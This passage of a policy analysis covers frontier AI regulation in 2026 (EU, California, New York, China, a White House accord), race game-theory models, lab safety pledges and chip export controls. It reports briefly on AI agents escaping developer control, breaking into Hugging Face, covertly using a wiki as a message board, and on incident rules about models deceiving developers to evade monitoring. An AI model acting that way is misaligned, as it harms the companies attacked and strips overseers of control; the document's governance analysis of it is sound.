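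The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them, mostly firms that weren't already in informal contact with the Office. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but a spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived. By September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. On September 11 a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls.

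By October the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, including the attack on Hugging Face. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on an unreleased model during a test. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. A provider could argue that the exclusion takes precedence, and the Commission could answer that the reference to development would then have almost nothing to apply to. Until a court decides, a lab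 can't be sure that the EU's rules apply only after release, so it has some reason to follow them during development too.

### California and New York

Most of the leading American labs are in California and are therefore subject to its laws. The governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The governor had earlier vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

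SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and update it every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months. SB 53 therefore covers unreleased models, while it is disputed whether the EU's rules do. It also protects employees who report dangers.

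California's duty to follow the published framework is an important step beyond the Seoul commitments, because a company that ignores its own thresholds now breaks the law rather than just a promise. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a lab with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same lab would be $1.2 billion.

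Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, the model must have deceived its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. That deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that only exposes data may not qualify.

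California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with a small amount of mostly public material. These are one side's claims, but the case already illustrates that the state struggled to get information despite SB 53's new reporting rules. It also illustrates that general law let the state seek a court order to change how the company works, a remedy SB 53 doesn't contain.

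New York's RAISE Act, as amended in early 2026, closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It covers large frontier developers, using the same $500 million revenue threshold, and also requires them to publish a safety framework. A developer has only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Congress could still override both state laws.

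### China's rules for AI services

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and purely internal use. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, in practice most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

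Registration works much like a licence, because the regulator can keep a service off the market until it is satisfied. This is a stronger power over release than the EU or California has. However, the assessment is mainly about content, and the Measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They set no compute threshold and don't address whether a model could escape its developer's control.

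China's rules have little reach abroad. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked for breaking them, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China anyway. China has a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules, but it doesn't meet the last of Bradford's conditions for rules to spread abroad, that firms can't separate the market from others, because these foreign firms have already done so. A Chinese lab can also separate the markets, by registering a filtered service at home and publishing weights for everyone else.

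### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Five of them develop frontier models: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk all signed. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

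1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are to ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls.
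4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", and under its text "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

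The Accord mostly describes current practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories had already adopted several of the measures and that similar safeguards had failed at OpenAI. The Accord's best feature is that its controls start during training, so they cover unreleased models, like the main one behind the Hugging Face attack. But the auditor answers to the company's own board, and the four layers set no level of risk at which work must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

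The Accord could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises controls it doesn't have, a state attorney general can use the promise to support a claim of deception, and California's suit already relies on OpenAI's public assurances. Such a claim is easier to make when the promise is specific, and most of the Accord is general.

### One release under every regime

Suppose a San Francisco lab with more than $500 million in revenue has signed both the EU Code and the Accord. On January 4, 2027, it starts a 60-day training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. On April 1, it begins selling access to the model in the United States and Europe. On April 10, it discovers that agents running on the model have broken into another company and copied its data, though nobody is hurt.

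The run performs 5 × 10^24 operations a day, so it passes the EU's threshold after two days and California's after twenty. The lab knew from its plans that the run would pass both thresholds, so its two weeks to notify the European Commission probably began before training did. In this example, the lab's frameworks are already public.

| Regime | What the lab files or publishes | When | Who could stop the model |
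|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice of the training run | January 20 at the latest | The Commission, in the EU only |
| | Model report to the AI Office; public summary of training content | By April 1 | |
| | First incident report | By April 15 | |
| California SB 53 | Summary of risks from internal use | About every three months | Nobody under SB 53; a court might under older law |
| | Public report on the model | By April 1 | |
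| | Incident report, if the break-in qualifies | By April 25 | |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident report, if the break-in qualifies | By April 13 | Nobody under the Act |
| China's Interim Measures | Nothing, unless the lab offers the model to the public there | Before any launch | The internet regulator, in China only |
| White House Accord | Nothing to any government; audit reports go to the board | No date | The lab itself |

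On April 1 the lab needs no approval from any authority in Europe or the United States to release the model. The AI Office receives the model report as sales begin, so any objections would normally come afterwards. Whether the lab tells the two states about the break-in depends on how it reads the definition of an incident. It probably has to report if the agents also tampered with its monitoring, but may not have to if they only stole data.

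The Commission could then order the lab to restrict the model, probably after weeks of dialogue. European customers would lose access, but the lab could keep selling the model in the United States and using it to build the next one. If the lab had published the weights on April 1, the order would come too late to restrict access even in Europe.

The lab's own national government has more power over it than any of these regimes does. According to KIberblick, American blocks in June 2026 on two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showed European developers how quickly they can lose access to a model.

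## How competition between states and firms weakens rules

Legislators in Europe and the United States could require labs to get permission before releasing a frontier model, but opponents argue that a country or company that accepts a strict rule alone will fall behind those that don't.

People call this situation a race. Strictly, a race is a contest in which finishing first brings a large advantage and each competitor can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. With AI, everyone would also share the harm if the winner took too few precautions. Whether the competitors can agree to slow down depends on how severe they think that harm would be and how they expect each other to act.

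### The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the security dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a few quantities to model a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace at which it does less work to reduce risk, and exactly one country builds AGI first.

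To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that arriving first is worth 10 to a country and arriving second is worth 2. If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. A country that holds back while the other accelerates has a 20% chance. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected damage of 1 from the more dangerous technology.

If both hold back, each can expect half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80% of 10 plus 20% of 2, minus 1, which is 7.4. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

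| Damage of 1 | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **A accelerates** | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, getting 7.4 instead of 6 if the other holds back and 5 instead of 2.6 if the other accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6 if both had held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

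Now suppose both governments come to believe that the damage would be 4, and nothing else changes.

| Damage of 4 | B holds back | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| **A accelerates** | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Accelerating against a country that holds back now brings 4.4 instead of 6, so neither side wants to break an agreement it trusts the other to keep. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate too, because it gets 2 by doing so and −0.4 by holding back.

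With these numbers the switch happens at a damage of 2.4, which is what a country gains by accelerating before it counts the damage. Holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival also holds back is greater than 2.4 divided by the damage. A government therefore has to be more than 60% sure that its rival will hold back if the damage is 4, but only more than 30% sure if the damage is 8. Verification, which means checking whether a rival is complying, can supply some of the confidence a government lacks.

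*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion from the probability of disaster. It assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Building it alone brings either victory, with value W, or disaster, with value −D. If a rival has stopped, building is worse than stopping too once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both estimated the probability of disaster to be at least that high.

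The post is correct that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but a country that dreads losing needs to be surer of its rival before it stops. A commenter noted that leaders who hope AI will let them live almost forever might value victory as much as they fear disaster, which would put their threshold at 50%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call superintelligence a "trust dilemma". People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under the same assumptions, a race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

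Governments also make this choice repeatedly, which can encourage restraint because a country that breaks an understanding this year can expect retaliation next year. But in the model, the arrival of AGI ends the game. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, so the belief that AGI is only a year or two away can by itself undermine restraint.

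A security dilemma can start even if neither side wants to win. One state takes a step to protect itself, its rival sees preparation for an attack and responds, and the first state takes the response as proof of hostility. The problem is worst when the same capability serves both defence and attack. For example, a model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in their own country's software can also find flaws in other countries' software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so they are likely to disagree about who is ahead.

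In the stag hunt above, suppose each government is 70% sure the other will hold back. The first then builds a large data centre for defensive work, and the second government's confidence falls to 50%. It should now accelerate, although neither wanted a race and the danger is the same as before.

### Racing to the precipice

In practice a lab can choose among many levels of caution, and it may have several rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, differences in capability mostly decide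 the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

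Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and vary what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, including its own.** Each has a 50% chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point adds half a point to that chance. It also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams keep full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.
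- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A weak team would rarely win with full precautions, so it risks little by cutting them. In equilibrium each team sets its safety at half its capability. The overall risk is 33%.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead. With a lead of 0.3 it sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the weaker team could overtake it and still keep some precautions, and would prefer that gamble to losing. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

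The model's formulas give these risks of disaster at µ = 2:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

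Knowing more about rivals doesn't always raise the risk either. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows even its own capability.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to this ignorance of capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Outsiders now estimate the gap between leading models in days, which Armstrong and colleagues' model implies is more dangerous. But that result concerns only knowledge of capabilities. The teams in the model can't make agreements and have no need to check each other's precautions, so the result isn't an argument against verification.

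The prisoner's dilemma in the two-country game depends mostly on the assumption that one winner takes everything. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this assumption. In 2025 the most-used model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price. If second place is worth 7 rather than 2 in the game, accelerating gains only 0.9, so a damage of 1 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect if a small lead grew into one that nobody could close.

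The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. They often do, but some work on controlling AI systems also makes them more useful to customers. Finally, Armstrong and colleagues may be too optimistic in leaving out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control, in the spirit of the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red".

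The finding that a team with a large enough lead can take full precautions without losing the race partly supports people who want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead of China so that it could "cash in" part of the lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that this requires China not to attack first and the US government to care about safety once it is ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. A lead also makes a lab safer only if the lab uses some of it for safety work.

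### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Several labs have written exceptions for competition into their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework, originally required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how its exception for competition grew. In the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic might also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also press the US government to act.

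OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must announce any such change. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it couldn't make a model safe enough. It turned some of its commitments, including protecting model weights from theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards.

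Anthropic (2026) blamed competition only in part. It also cited the limits of its tests, which often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't make a strong claim that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models had come out. Its other reasons were that some safeguards couldn't be achieved by any company alone and that the political climate was hostile to regulation.

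Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, puts more weight on rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

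An appendix to the policy reads like a strategy for a stag hunt. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly powerful model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will delay its own models until it matches their level of protection. It will also delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. But both promises depend on information that Anthropic admits it will often lack and that rivals have good reasons to withhold.

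Williams and Freund, who both write for the research organisation GovAI, set out four arguments against the revision. First, it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. Second, a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a published report is not. Third, other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. Fourth, if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

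They still came to view the change more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger burdensome duties. The new policy requires regular risk reports that cover some unreleased models, although Anthropic mostly assesses itself.

The revision is fairly good evidence that competition weakens promises about future models. It is weaker evidence that competition changes how companies act, since it removed no existing safeguard. Anthropic is also describing its own motives, and a company that wants to keep selling has an interest in saying that its rivals leave it no choice.

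### Competition as a reason to regulate less

The EU had mixed reasons for postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its official reasons were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply weren't ready and that some member states hadn't yet named the authorities to enforce the rules.

Competition added to the pressure to delay the EU's AI Act. In a 2024 report for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed regulation for holding back European technology firms. In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act. Draghi called for a pause on its rules for high-risk systems that September. Meanwhile, the US government was threatening tariffs over European digital regulation.

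The unfinished standards were probably reason enough for some delay. Competition helps explain why the Commission postponed the rules instead of speeding up the standards. The delay did little for frontier developers because it didn't apply to general-purpose models.

Companies in the United States make the China argument more openly. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year OpenAI sent the White House a set of national AI policy proposals that mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules for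 training data.

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), describing AI as an arms race lowers ambitions for regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. The arms-race argument is most prominent in the United States, but politicians and companies in China use it too.

It is harder to establish how many rules the argument has stopped. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker law, although China was no less of a competitor by then.

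### Whether the race is partly rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story of a race between the United States and China "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that the idea's promoters are mostly Western companies and officials, many of whom gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. In his view, the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

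Transformer's article describes the Chinese side in detail, though it isn't independent support because it draws on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The current five-year plan says only that China will "explore" paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power to pursue it. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

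Transformer also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

Such claims can do harm even if they are false, because in a stag hunt each side acts on what it expects the other to do. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. It was released during a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that this opening made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. If enough officials in Beijing conclude that Washington will never hold back, they have a reason to accelerate, which would make the American warnings true.

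There are good reasons to take the race seriously. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's AI business have all said they want to build AGI, and published plans may not reveal a government's intentions. A Chinese company can also put pressure on American labs without any state plan, as Moonshot does by following a few months behind. Rendall and colleagues find no clear evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but think it may feel compelled to start. They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China.

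If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the closest race is between American companies, the United States has more freedom to regulate than its politicians claim. One federal law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so none of them would fall behind the others. The United States would lose some of its lead over China, but a rule that slowed all three companies by a few weeks would leave most of it intact.

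### Liability, customers and voters

The two-country game also shows why liability can deter acceleration more than fear of the danger does. In that model, the damage is the same whether one side accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival is already accelerating does better by joining in, however great the damage. Only a country that accelerates pays a penalty, so it can avoid the penalty by holding back.

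Suppose two companies face the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, and a court makes any company that accelerates pay 3. Accelerating alone now brings 4.4 instead of 7.4, and accelerating together brings 2 instead of 5. Holding back brings 6 if the rival also holds back and 2.6 if the rival accelerates, so it is the better choice either way, and neither company needs to trust the other. If the court can reach only one of them, that company still holds back, but it gets 2.6 while its rival gets 7.4. American opponents of regulation fear this outcome with China.

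A penalty only works if it is large enough, and SB 53's fines are too small. A court order or a large damages award could have far more effect, which makes California's suit against OpenAI an important test.

Customers can reward caution too. A bank that lets AI agents work on its systems has good reason to avoid a model known for breaking into other companies' systems. But customers pay mainly for their own safety, so they have much less reason to pay more for a model that won't help a stranger design a biological weapon.

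Voters have a broader interest. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In Congress, public opinion can also defeat the argument that regulating AI would let China get ahead. Lawfare reports that supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, after governors and child-safety groups had campaigned against it.

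## Alliances and chip export controls

A federal law could slow American labs but not Chinese ones. Many people in Washington therefore want to slow Chinese developers directly, by using export controls to cut off the chips they need. Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of goods to certain countries or require a licence to sell them there. They work only if nearly every country that makes the goods takes part, so the United States has looked for partners, and China has started to organise its own.

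An alliance in AI governance is a group of states that share benefits and rules with each other and withhold something from outsiders. A treaty open to all, such as the 1972 ban on biological weapons, withholds nothing because any state that accepts the duties can join. A trade bloc treats outsiders worse, but mostly through tariffs, and outsiders can still buy if they pay.

The closest precedent for today's chip export controls is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War. Mastanduno (2025) finds that conditions for cooperation were better under CoCom than they are now, but that disputes among its members still disrupted American alliances.

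### How chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. BIS scores each chip by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

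American law also covers chips made in foreign factories. An advanced chip made in Taiwan with American software or equipment needs an American licence, just as one made in the United States would. Nearly every advanced factory uses such equipment. Japan and the Netherlands require export licences for the chipmaking machines their own companies build, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced model to China.

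The controls are effective because so few companies can do this work. Chinese firms design capable chips, but they struggle to make them in volume without ASML's best machines. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an industry analyst who names those machines as a remaining bottleneck. David Feith, a former Trump administration official who supports the controls, puts 2026 production on the American side at the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. Huawei's figure is between 62,000 and 160,000, so the American side makes at least 43 times as much.

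### The H200 sales

Washington has not applied the controls consistently. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. From January 2026, BIS reviewed applications case by case, and the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that ten companies won approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

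China then blocked most of the chips that the US had approved for export. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). By November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and an estimated 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without import approval. Nvidia announced that month that it had stopped shipping, but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the previous quarter, which would be about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sales, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

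Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American hardware. Beijing's refusal is fairly strong evidence against this. A Georgetown researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) thinks the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better foreign chips.

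### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by renting chips in another country's data centre. A rule in force since November 19 closes that route, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million. About 760 H200s would reach it, which is under 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip training cluster. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

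The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears buyers there will pass them on. American-owned operators are exempt. At the same time, BIS formally dropped a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had never enforced. American controls therefore cover chips much more closely than models.

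Smuggling also weakens the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

### What the controls have achieved

Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described the shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint, according to Feith. They have little reason to exaggerate a weakness to their investors. Yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only three months to most of a year. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia chips that the controls bar China from buying. If so, the controls have made frontier work in China harder without preventing it, and nobody yet knows what well-enforced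 controls would do.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under loose controls, Chinese firms rent from large American cloud companies. Under strict controls, the United States stops smuggling, unlicensed renting and H200 sales. The estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

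| US advantage in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls widen the gap in both columns. But opponents argue that strict controls will cause Chinese production to grow quickly. If they are right, the choice is between loose controls with slow growth and strict controls with quick growth, and the United States has a fivefold advantage in 2030 either way. Even then, strict controls would give it a twelvefold advantage in 2027, compared with sevenfold under loose ones. So the case for strict controls is strongest if the next two years matter most, as people who expect recursive self-improvement soon believe.

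### The distillation dispute

A developer can also benefit from a rival's chips by distilling the rival's model, which means training its own model on that model's outputs. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

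Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers often use it to make small versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models with their products. Accounts differ on how much it helps. An unnamed American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

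Chip controls can't stop distillation, because a Chinese developer needs only access to an American model to collect its outputs, and it can get that access through accounts in other countries. But the developer still needs chips to train its own model and serve its users, and it can copy an ability only after an American model has it, so distillation better explains how a company can stay close behind the leader than how it could take the lead.

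### Pax Silica

The largest American-led grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists its founders as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

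Its declaration is not binding. In June, thirty-five economies also signed a statement on AI policy, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The projects so far are small. An American official cited three to the news agency IANS, in *AI security* (2026): a $50 million aid package for a logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco in the autumn. A proposed $250 million fund would buy less than a tenth of the chips in one large training cluster, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found it unclear how the signatories would pay for it.

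According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some Indian commentators saw Pax Silica as a "club" whose members could cut outsiders off from essential parts of the chip supply chain. For now, though, each member restricts exports under its own laws, and membership doesn't guarantee chips. Singapore is a founder, but BIS still put it on the list of five countries that need licences. Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica is unfocused, is too centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico, but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

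### The World AI Cooperation Organization

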